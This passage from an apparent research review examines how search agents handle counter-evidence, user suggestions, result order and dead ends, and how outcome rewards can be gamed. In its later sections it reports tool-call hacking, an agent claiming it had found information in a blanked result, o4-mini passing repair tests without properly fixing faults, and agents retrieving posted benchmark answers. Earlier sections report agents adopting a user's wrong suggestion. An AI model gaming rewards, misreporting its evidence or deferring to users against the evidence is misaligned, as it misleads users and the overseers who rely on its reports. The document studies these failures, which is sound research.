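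Liu, Zhu and colleagues also compare GLM 5.1, which tends to settle on a candidate early and verify it, with Kimi K2.6, which tends to try many angles. GLM 5.1 was more accurate overall (74.1% against 69.2%) and used fewer searches (a median of 14 against 22). Each model was right on some questions that the other got wrong, 109 for GLM 5.1 and 68 for Kimi K2.6.

In one of those 68, the answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. The clues included the height of the capitol building, the rate of population growth and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. Kimi K2.6 went through candidate states and capitals, checked them against the clues and arrived at Idaho. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean the answer was outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, found a way to make every remaining clue fit, and answered "Himalayan monal". The two agents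 used almost the same number of searches, 37 and 38.

GLM 5.1's trajectory shows the behaviour people usually mean by confirmation bias. Kimi K2.6 also searched for places it had apparently thought of itself, but its checks could rule them out. A count of queries based on a model's own ideas would not show this difference.

Early commitment worked better on a question about an article from 2020. GLM 5.1 narrowed down the clues until it identified the article's author. Kimi K2.6 guessed at details such as the game *Animal Crossing* and the life skill "patience", and used up its budget after 90 searches without finding the author.

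### Questions that memory cannot answer

To keep agents from answering from memory, Fan and colleagues built LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark of 335 new questions. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They took these facts from regularly updated sources, such as databases of films, sports results and software vulnerabilities, and excluded widely reported events. One question describes the themes and production companies of an eight-minute film released in March 2026 and asks for its title.

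Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract reports drops of roughly 25 to 40 percentage points, but the individual drops range from 13.8 to 35.8.

The new questions seem to be about as hard for people as the BrowseComp questions. Human searchers, who had to try for at least two hours before giving up, solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models did worse on the new questions because they could no longer verify answers from memory.

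If that were the main reason, the models that remembered most should have fallen furthest. The results for the six models in the blocked-index experiment do not show this clearly:

| Model | Correct from memory | BrowseComp with search | New questions with search | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
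| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

The first column counts a question as correct if any of four attempts is correct, while the scores with search are averages over four attempts. MiniMax M2.5 answered about twice as many questions from memory as GLM 5.1, but its score fell slightly less. Memory can also help in ways the first column doesn't measure, such as supplying an intermediate fact or suggesting where to look. Recent, obscure pages may also be harder to find through the single search service the agents used.

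*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using 800 automatically generated questions, half in English and half in Chinese, whose answers depend on facts from 2026. On the English questions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without. Three other models scored 23 to 28 points lower than on BrowseComp, although their BrowseComp scores came from the developers' reports. The limit of 40 tool calls caused part of the difficulty. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit less often and scored 34.5%.

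Both benchmarks show that scores on older questions overstate how well agents find unfamiliar facts. They don't show that agents search in a biased way, because an unbiased researcher would also do worse without background knowledge. Fan and colleagues found that agents solved many BrowseComp questions in a few turns and needed more turns on the new questions, but anyone would need fewer turns if they already suspected the answer.

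Fan and colleagues recommend training that rewards agents for discovering answers through evidence rather than guessing and then verifying. But they did not compare the agents with the same models before search training, so they cannot tell whether training caused the dependence on memory. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) attributes a related problem to the "base model". In science tasks that required hypothesis testing, agents ignored evidence in 68% of trajectories and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the software around the model. But "base model" apparently means the model inside the agent, including all of its training, so this finding doesn't show whether search training is the cause either.

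### A game that exposes one-sided tests

Researchers can't easily tell whether a web query could have exposed a mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues avoided this problem by giving language models a version of Wason's number game. Each game starts with three numbers that fit four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. The model guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers and learns whether they fit the hidden rule. It does this for 45 rounds without being told whether its guesses are right. A second model translates each guess into a short program, which checks whether the three numbers proposed next fit that guess.

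In one example, the starting numbers are 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three are even. A model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets "yes" both times and keeps its guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have exposed the mistake, because the answer would also have been "yes" even though the last two numbers differ.

Jhaveri and colleagues report on eight models, three of which played both with and without a long stretch of reasoning before each response. Each of the resulting eleven versions played 80 games. All of them ran more tests that fitted their guess than tests that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14, or about one to seven, to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. GPT-4o won nine games, all with its first guess, so it never found a rule through its tests.

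Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. But longer reasoning raised success without raising the ratio, as the three models that played in both modes show:

| Model | Success, no long reasoning | Success, long reasoning | Ratio, no long reasoning | Ratio, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

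Reasoning may have helped the models form better guesses or learn more from each result, even though their tests became more one-sided. Each comparison uses the same model, so the difference comes from how the model worked, not from additional training.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of good testing. Klayman and Ha's argument implies that a test that fits the current guess can still show that the guess is too broad. A few of the hidden rules, such as "all end with 1", are quite narrow. If several rules are equally likely, the most informative test is the one that divides them most evenly, whether or not it fits the current guess.

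A further experiment supports this point. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules, said that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Telling the models to consider opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger ones, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05. Their success rate barely changed, staying at 79% for one and rising from 77% to 79% for the other. The researchers suggest that the task had become too easy for a better strategy to matter much.

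The list of rules seems to have raised the models' ratios even without the instruction. The three models' ratios were between 0.55 and 1.00, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 in the original game. The shorter games make the comparison rough, but the result resembles the finding that undergraduates tried harder to disconfirm hypotheses when they did not also have to generate them. A model may run one-sided tests partly because it has not generated a rival explanation.

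### Can instructions or training change the habit?

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the example, construct numbers that are opposite in that respect, and test them. "Dual-Goal" asks it to find two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for sets called MED, as in the experiment by Tweney and colleagues. The averages were:

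| | Success, long reasoning | Ratio, long reasoning | Success, no long reasoning | Ratio, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

The paper's main result, a rise in average success from 42% to 56%, combines the two instructions and covers only the runs with long reasoning. Without long reasoning, Think-in-Opposites helped a little and Dual-Goal made results worse. This may be because a model needs long reasoning to work out what an opposite test would be.

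The researchers then tried to make the habit permanent. They recorded the tests that a model chose under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, including those from games it lost, and trained a model to imitate them without the instruction and with no reward for winning. Qwen3-32B trained on its own recorded tests improved from 41% to 64%, about as much as it had with the instruction. Qwen3-8B improved from 21% to 35%, just short of statistical significance. Qwen3-8B reached 59% when it imitated the larger model's recorded tests, though it also reached 44% when it imitated the larger model's ordinary play.

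Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether the habit carried over to a task in which a model has to discover which objects switch on a machine, and by what rule. After training on the number game, the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 57% to 77%. The 8-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 32% to 34%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Results on mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern. The models attempted competition problems and had up to five more tries after being told that an answer was wrong. On AIME 2025, one set of these problems, the trained 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60%, compared with 33% for the untrained one. On a second set, the figures were 40% and 30%. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were small and not statistically significant. Because the experimenter told the models when they were wrong, this test measured whether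 they could abandon a failed approach, not whether they would look for the failure themselves.

Search agents rarely get feedback as clear as that in the number game, where every test returns a truthful yes or no. A search for counter-evidence may return nothing relevant, or a page that is wrong. In exploratory tests, Xiao and Yu told search agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, or to open at least one source for each candidate answer. Opening counter-evidence more often did not necessarily make the agents' answers more accurate.

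## What do agents do with evidence against their answer?

Some agents never retrieve the evidence against an answer, some retrieve it but don't open it, and some open it and still give the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu found models of each kind, as well as three that a wrong suggestion did not mislead. Their method shows at which of these stages an agent fails. A count of how much retrieved evidence agents use, such as the one in LiveBrowseComp, does not show this. In Xiao and Yu's main experiment, however, the user suggested the wrong answer, so the results are better evidence of how agents treat a suggestion than of how they treat their own guesses.

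### Checking a wrong suggestion

One of the 200 document collections in this experiment concerns a fictional work, the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents support the true author, Dagny Vantiel, and three support Maren Corvane. The rest are irrelevant. The agent has a reason to prefer Vantiel: the documents supporting Vantiel are firsthand records from the time, while those supporting Corvane were written later.

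In the control condition, the user only asks who the author was. In the test condition, the user also says they believe it was Maren Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The three documents supporting Vantiel are then the counter-evidence. The agent can make eight tool calls, each of which runs a search or opens a document. A search returns the titles and short snippets of up to three documents.

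If the agent searches for "Tannerholt Meridian Tables author", it may see both names in the results, open a document for each and notice that the records supporting Vantiel are older. If it searches for "Maren Corvane Tannerholt Meridian Tables" instead, the three documents that name Corvane could fill the page, because the search tool ranks documents by keywords. An agent that stopped there would tell the user that it had checked and that they were right.

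### Where agents lose the counter-evidence

The table compares the two conditions, with the control first in each pair of percentages. The last column covers only trials in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Adopted the wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
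| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
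| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

Even without a suggestion, agents found no counter-evidence in about a quarter of the collections. Five of the nine models each retrieved it in exactly 151 of the 200 collections, which suggests that the collections and the search tool were the main limit.

GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's faster models, went wrong in what it searched for. It usually failed to retrieve the counter-evidence, and the wrong suggestion reduced its retrieval rate by 55.5 points. When Luna did retrieve counter-evidence, it always opened it and then adopted the wrong answer no more often than in the control condition.

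Qwen3-Next still retrieved counter-evidence in about two thirds of trials but often left it unopened. When it retrieved counter-evidence, it opened some in 77% of trials without a suggestion but in only 39% of trials with the wrong suggestion. This is the experiment's closest parallel to people's preference for articles that agree with them.

With a wrong answer suggested to it, MiniMax M2.5 retrieved counter-evidence as often as it did without the suggestion and opened it only slightly less often. But it adopted the suggested answer in 45% of the trials in which it had opened evidence against that answer. This figure overstates the suggestion's effect, because MiniMax adopted the same wrong answer in 23% of such trials without the suggestion. GLM-5 is a clearer case of overriding the evidence, since its rate rose from 1% without the suggestion to 25% with it.

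A rough calculation shows how much of each loss comes from unopened evidence. Without a suggestion, Luna avoided the wrong answer in 81% of the trials in which it opened counter-evidence. If it would have done equally well in the trials where the suggestion kept it from opening any, the 55-point fall in opening would lower its accuracy by about 45 points, close to the actual loss of 43.5. By the same calculation, unopened evidence accounts for about 32 points of Qwen3-Next's 34-point loss, but only about 5 of MiniMax's 21.5. Most of MiniMax's loss must therefore come from how it weighed the evidence.

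Xiao and Yu detected no harm from the wrong suggestion in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The results for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 were precise enough to rule out a change of more than five points in either direction. Xiao and Yu excluded Claude Fable 5 because it returned many empty responses, more often in one condition than in the other.

### Is this bias or trust in the user?

An agent may follow a suggestion because it trusts the user, because it has learned to please users, or because the suggestion biases its search. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. When the user suggested the correct author, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points, depending on the model. Luna's accuracy rose the most after a correct suggestion and fell the most after a wrong one.

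Luna's trust could even pay off. If the user is right with probability *r*, the suggestion changes Luna's expected accuracy by

30.5*r* − 43.5(1 − *r*)

points. This is positive when *r* is above about 0.59, so Luna would do better with suggestions from a user who is right two thirds of the time than with none. But the user in the experiment had asked for a check, and an agent that mostly returns the user's own belief is not providing one.

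Xiao and Yu also tested a condition in which the agents stated an initial hypothesis before searching, to separate the agent's own hypothesis from the user's. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain was large enough to count as a detected effect. The agents thus showed little sign of harm from committing to a guess. But this is a weak test of confirmation bias, because the people and works were fictional and the agents had no prior knowledge to base a guess on. A model with partial knowledge of a real answer might stick to it more strongly.

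The wording of the queries is another complication. When the user suggested a wrong answer, 79% of Luna's queries contained the suggested name, compared with 14% without the suggestion. The share of its searches that returned more documents for the wrong answer than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%. Luna may have been looking for support, or it may have copied the user's words into a keyword search that returned one-sided results. Rerunning the test with a broader search engine, as Leung and Urminsky did with people, would help distinguish between these explanations.

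An agent can copy the suggested name into its queries and still find counter-evidence. Opus 5 also used the suggested name more often, in 29% of its queries, up from 16%, but it retrieved counter-evidence slightly more often than before. Searching for the user's answer does little harm if the agent also runs a query that could return a different one.

The documents are also unusually short, with a median length of 17 to 18 words. A snippet can show which answer a document supports, so Qwen3-Next may have seen some of the counter-evidence without opening it. If so, part of its failure to open documents was a failure to act on what it had seen. On the web, where a snippet is a tiny part of a page, an agent that didn't open a page would miss much more.

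### When the wrong answer comes first

A search engine can favour an answer even when the user hasn't suggested one. In a separate set of 200 collections, Xiao and Yu kept the same documents on the first page of results and changed only their order. One question is who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. On the first page, one document names Maren Morrow (the wrong answer), one names Ines Ashdown (the right answer), and one is irrelevant. The agent has three tool calls.

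Putting the document with the wrong answer first made nearly every model adopt that answer more often. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66.0 for MiniMax, with Opus 5 at 26.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 45.5. The direction of the effect is uncertain for Fable 5 because of missing responses. When the agents received all the relevant documents in full and could not search, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points.

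Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer only when it had not opened the document with the right answer. When the wrong answer was listed first, it opened the document with the right answer in 58 of 200 trials and never adopted the wrong answer in those. It adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the document with the right answer in 193 of 200 trials but still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of those. In the experiment with suggestions, GPT-5.6 Sol never adopted the wrong answer after opening counter-evidence.

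The difference probably comes from the evidence. In the authorship experiment, the older records gave agents a reason to prefer one answer. In the symposium example, an agent that uses its last two calls to open the two relevant documents sees one supporting each name. Morrow's is the symposium's bulletin and Ashdown's is a set of recollections, so Morrow, the wrong answer, arguably has the better source. The full collection has three documents for Ashdown and two for Morrow, but an agent with three calls may never discover this. Sol may therefore be breaking a tie in favour of the first result rather than dismissing good evidence. The agents without search saw all five documents, so the two set-ups differ in more than the order of the evidence.

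An agent can also decline to choose. In one trial, Haiku 4.5 opened both documents and reported that the sources conflicted. GLM-5 declined in 89% of trials, which helps explain why order affected it least. Opus 5 declined in only 3%.

### Leaving a dead end

A series of failed searches is also evidence, since it suggests that the agent is looking in the wrong place. To test whether agents respond to it, Xiao and Yu used questions that take four steps to answer. One asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The correct route leads from the event to a delegation, then to its leader, Dagny Hollman, and finally to Cobalt Laboratories. Another route starts with the organising committee and leads to an unrelated company.

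Before the agent began, the researchers filled its history with either ten steps along the wrong route or ten neutral steps to control for length. They then gave it twelve tool calls of its own and counted a switch if at least one search returned mostly documents from the correct route.

Without a history, every model switched in every trial. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of trials after the neutral history and in 23.5% after the dead end. The length of the history therefore accounts for 13 points of its fall from 100%, and the dead end for the other 63.5. Two dead-end steps were enough to cause a large drop. MiniMax always switched, and the seven other models were 3.6 to 17.4 points less likely to switch after the dead end than after the neutral history, but still found the correct route in at least 82% of trials.

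Models that resisted one kind of misleading start did not consistently resist another. MiniMax left every dead end but was the most sensitive to the order of results. Opus 5 ignored the wrong suggestion but was 15 points less likely to switch after a dead end, a larger drop than in most of the other models. A single tendency to protect the current answer does not easily explain these patterns.

### Does it help to ask for counter-evidence?

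Xiao and Yu tested six models with their two instructions, to seek evidence against the leading hypothesis and to read both sides. In every test, the user made a wrong suggestion. The table shows the changes in percentage points compared with the same wrong suggestion and no extra instruction.

| Model | Seek evidence against: opened counter-evidence | Seek evidence against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
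|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling models to seek opposing evidence helped most of those that had failed to find or open it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered nearly all of the accuracy it had lost, and Qwen3-Next recovered about two thirds. Telling models to read both sides helped less, probably because an agent can't open a source for a candidate its searches never found.

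With the suggestion, GLM-5 already opened counter-evidence nearly as often as without it, so the instruction must have changed what it did after opening that evidence. GLM-5 lost 21.2 points with the suggestion and gained 30.1 when the instruction was added, so the instruction did more than cancel the suggestion's effect. Part of the gain may have come from the roughly one-fifth of trials in which GLM-5 had declined to choose without the instruction.

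MiniMax opened counter-evidence as often as it had without any suggestion, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. This may be because in some trials it already favoured the correct author, and the instruction sent it to find support for the wrong one. Each collection contains three documents that support the correct answer and three that contradict it, so an agent that weighs sources badly can abandon a correct answer.

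These tests were exploratory, and the researchers did not try the instructions when the user's suggestion was correct. An agent that always searches for evidence against its leading answer might lose some of the accuracy that a correct suggestion brings.

A more elaborate option is to have separate agents look for counter-evidence. In *FALCA*, Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a system in which such agents search for evidence against each candidate answer. The system's average score on five benchmarks was 64.7 with these agents and 52.8 without them.

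### When real search results conflict

On the web, agents face more and longer documents, and the right answer may not be in any of them. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of 254 questions, called Seal-Hard, for which an ordinary search returns either a mixture of correct and misleading answers or no correct answer at all. A subset of 111 questions, Seal-0, contains only those that several older models failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts, so those models score zero because of how the researchers chose the questions.

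Search results can make a model abandon correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of the Seal-Hard questions correctly without search and 11.0% when Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into its prompt. The drop came mostly from older facts. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose from 6.2% to 7.8% on fast-changing questions. As with the blocked index in LiveBrowseComp, the loss does not seem to come from the model keeping its own answers despite the evidence. However, DeepSeek-R1 did not choose the queries or pages, so this result only concerns how it used the evidence it was given.

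Models can also drop a correct conclusion during their own reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was asked how many times a US team has won the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, since 1997. It identified a win by MIT in 2022 and suspected that it was the only one, but then answered that there had been none.

Pham and colleagues report that models do worse when search results are uniformly unhelpful than when they conflict. Their figures are only weak evidence that the type of search result causes the difference. GPT-5 scored 62.7% on questions with unhelpful results and 64.6% on those with conflicting results, but the gap was similar when it answered the same two groups without search (36.4% and 38.9%). The questions with unhelpful results may just be harder.

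Newer models do much better on SealQA, but it remains difficult. GPT-5 reached 63.8% on Seal-Hard and 43.2% on Seal-0. Kimi K2.5 ranks first of the six models on LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard, with 57.4%. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on the 64 fast-changing questions in Seal-Hard. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 35.9%. Some reference answers were out of date, so these scores may be slightly too low. Five researchers who each tried 50 Seal-Hard questions averaged 38.8% with free use of Google, and 50.4% when given five pages per question, one of which contained the answer.

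Hu and colleagues also examined where the failures arise, using the 64 questions and 80 others about changing facts. They first checked whether the agent had retrieved the necessary evidence. Then they gave the model only the documents that support the correct answer. If it answered correctly, they added the other documents from its search and asked again. A model that failed this last test could use the right evidence by itself, but not alongside misleading documents.

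GPT-5.4 had a problem using the evidence in 88.9% of its failures and a problem finding it in 27.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. A single failure could involve both problems. On these questions, the strongest agents therefore resemble GLM-5 and MiniMax more than Luna. But the test doesn't establish which answer the agent favoured before it read the documents, so it can't show that the agent was defending one.

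To see which misleading documents do the most damage, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents and no search tool. They kept the number of misleading documents similar and changed their type:

| Misleading documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages about a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| Also old claims with new dates and invented claims, from visibly dubious websites | 43.1% |
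| The same types, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The model's answers depended heavily on the dates and website names attached to documents. When the researchers swapped the website names of correct and misleading documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping the dates lowered it by 7.3 points. Preferring recent pages from reputable sites is usually sensible, but an agent that does this can be misled by an old claim with a new date.

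Asking a model to judge each document before answering helped against the most deceptive document sets. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 57.6% when it could see the web addresses and from 34.0% to 43.1% when it could not. When the misleading pages were only outdated, accuracy fell slightly, from 64.6% to 62.5%. If an agent already opens counter-evidence and overrides it, telling it to judge each document may be more useful than telling it to search more.

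## Can an agent earn the reward without using the evidence it finds?

An agent can earn an outcome reward without using the evidence it finds. Suppose the model in the fragrance example had already memorized that Britney Spears launched Curious and was born in McComb. It could have run a search on any subject, ignored the results and answered from memory. It would have earned the same reward as a model that worked out the answer from the passages.

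### Why a search is easier to fake than a calculation

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts search with tools that execute something, such as a code interpreter. If an agent has to add up 10,000 numbers, it can hardly guess the total, so a correct answer is good evidence that it ran a program and used the output. But search results affect the answer only through the agent's reading of them. A grader can check that the agent searched and that its answer is right, but not whether the answer would have been different without the search.

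Many developers combine the reward for a correct answer with one for correct format:

*R* = λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer

The format score checks, for example, whether the agent put its query between the right markers. Neither this score nor the score for the final answer depends on what the search returned, so an agent that formats its query properly and then answers correctly from memory earns the full reward. Training then reinforces the unused search along with the answer.

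Coding agents can also pass automatic tests without properly fixing the fault. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed attempts at 498 software repair tasks and found that OpenAI's o4-mini had done this on five of them. A reviewer can discover this by reading the submitted code, but it is harder to detect in search, where the record may look the same whether or not the agent used the results.

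### What is tool-call hacking?

Ma and colleagues define tool-call hacking as a form of reward hacking in which an agent follows the required format and gives correct answers, but its reasoning and actions do not depend on what its tools return. They describe two signs of it. The agent sends nearly all its calls to one tool, whatever the question, and its reasoning or answers stay the same when someone changes the content of the results.

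Ma and colleagues trained a version of DeepResearcher, one of the agents in the SeekBench comparison, with the usual format and answer rewards. They gave it an additional source of information besides web search and a browser. After training, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser. Web search returned titles and short snippets, so the agent rarely read a page. Ma and colleagues explain that once using a tool has led to rewards early in training, the algorithm keeps reinforcing its use, and the reward does not correct the neglect of other tools.

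An agent that prefers one tool may still use the evidence it finds. Search snippets are enough to answer many short factual questions, so an agent that reads them carefully might have little reason to open pages.

A second, more telling sign comes from a test in which Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information it was looking for and moved on to its next check, although the result contained no evidence it could have used. The researchers report seeing this pattern across many questions, but they print only one example and give no rate. The example shows that a trained agent can behave this way, but not how often it does.

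### A reward for depending on the evidence

The Proof-of-Use remedy gives every retrieved item an identifier. After each result, the model must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, which items it relies on. A step earns +1 if this statement is well formed and consistent and cites items that exist. Otherwise, it earns −1.

A model could learn to fill in such a form without reading anything, so the training software also tampers with the evidence. It picks one step of the trajectory and measures the probability that the model calls the result helpful, before the change (*q*) and after it (*q*′):

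- If the model had called the result helpful, the software replaces the cited items with text on an unrelated topic. The reward is *q* − *q*′.
- If the model had called the result unhelpful, the software replaces one item with invented text that looks relevant. The reward is *q*′ − *q*.

A model whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2 when the software removes the cited evidence earns a reward of 0.7. A model that calls everything helpful with a probability of 0.9 earns nothing, because removing the evidence doesn't change its probability.

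A third reward covers the final answer. It mixes correctness with a judge's score for how well the cited items support the answer:

answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

The weight α shrinks as the model gets more questions right, so support matters most early in training. The total reward is the average of the citation, tampering and answer rewards, or −1 if the format is invalid.

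Under this design, a model could still learn to recognise helpful pages, answer from memory and cite a page that happens to agree. The tampering tests whether the model's verdict on a page depends on the page, but not whether its answer does. The support score would not detect the problem either, because a page can support an answer that the model did not take from it. Another weakness is that the invented text need not be true, so the model earns a reward for judging a page more helpful merely because it looks relevant. That could do harm on the web, where misleading pages often look relevant.

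Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which first imitated trajectories written by OpenAI's GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language-model judge accepted. The last column is the plain average over seven question sets.

| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, web tools only | 64.3 | 66.6 | 61.8 |
| DeepResearcher, larger set of tools | 61.7 | 67.4 | 60.2 |
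| Proof-of-Use, imitation only | 45.5 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Proof-of-Use, full training | 67.2 | 78.0 | 67.4 |

Proof-of-Use was also less affected by an irrelevant tool. When Ma and colleagues added one on a set of biomedical questions, Proof-of-Use's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

Measured by F1, which scores word overlap, Proof-of-Use beats the original DeepResearcher by 3.3 points on average instead of 5.6, and other agents outscore it on three of the seven sets. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the new rewards, because DeepResearcher had no GPT-5 trajectories to imitate. Ma and colleagues don't report how often the trained agent's answers change when its evidence changes, although the definition of tool-call hacking depends on this. Their results show that the agent is more accurate and its tool use more varied, and make it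 plausible, but not certain, that it relies more on what it retrieves.

### Does the reasoning follow from the retrieved text?

Another approach is to read what the agent writes between its searches. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured three links in each trajectory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each query followed from the reasoning before it, and whether the reasoning after each search result used that result properly. For the third link, between reasoning and answer, they checked whether the answer appeared in the agent's last piece of reasoning.

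The table shows four agents trained with outcome rewards, including a version of Search-R1 with an added format reward and an agent called DeSA. All have 7 billion parameters, and the figures are percentages on HotpotQA.

| Agent | Exact match | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning follows from results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
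| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

The agents are about equally accurate, but how often their reasoning follows from the search results ranges from 16% to 59%. Search-R1 scores 56.4% on this measure but only 0.08 for groundedness in SeekBench, probably because SeekBench counts a step that only states a plan as ungrounded.

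Such scores can miss evidence that an agent uses without writing about it, since the passages it retrieves stay in the text that the model reads. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward often made its next query without commenting on the results of the last one, and continued until it ran out of searches and had to answer. Its accuracy was still as high as that of the ordinary version. A low score therefore means that a reader can't follow how the agent got from its sources to its answer, but not necessarily that the agent ignored the sources. Conversely, an agent could summarise a passage correctly and then answer from memory.

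Zhou and colleagues then added small bonuses to the exact-match reward:

*R* = exact match + 0.05 × (reasoning follows from results) + 0.02 × (answer appears in reasoning)

The most accurate version used only the first bonus. On average across seven sets of questions, it raised the share of reasoning that followed from the results from 60.8% to 69.7%, and exact match from 43.1% to 44.7%. For the version with both bonuses, the paper highlights relative increases of about 14% in the link between results and reasoning and 7.7% in the link between reasoning and answer. These are increases of 8.5 and 6.2 percentage points.

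The improvement was uneven. On Natural Questions, the share of reasoning that followed from the results rose from 76.2% to 93.3%, but on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions need several facts, it went from 34.9% to 35.4%. Part of the gain may also reflect how it was measured. Zhou and colleagues used the same smaller model, trained to imitate Claude's judgements, both to award the bonus and to measure the result. Its judgements matched a human's on 91 of 100 examples, but an agent trained against it could still learn to write the kind of reasoning that gets the bonus.

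Zhou and colleagues normally introduced the bonus after the first pass through the training questions. When they applied it from the start, the faithfulness score rose to 76.6%, but exact match was 43.3% instead of 44.7%. They interpret this as reward hacking, with the model pursuing the bonus at the expense of the answer. The evidence for that is thin, because training without a bonus did no better than 43.3%. Compared with that baseline, the early bonus may have produced an agent that explained itself better and was just as accurate.

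### When the answer is posted online

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a test by finding the answers online and using them. Researchers publish the questions and answers of many benchmarks, and others copy them to websites that a search agent may visit. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in the logs of three agents from the search company Perplexity. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets.

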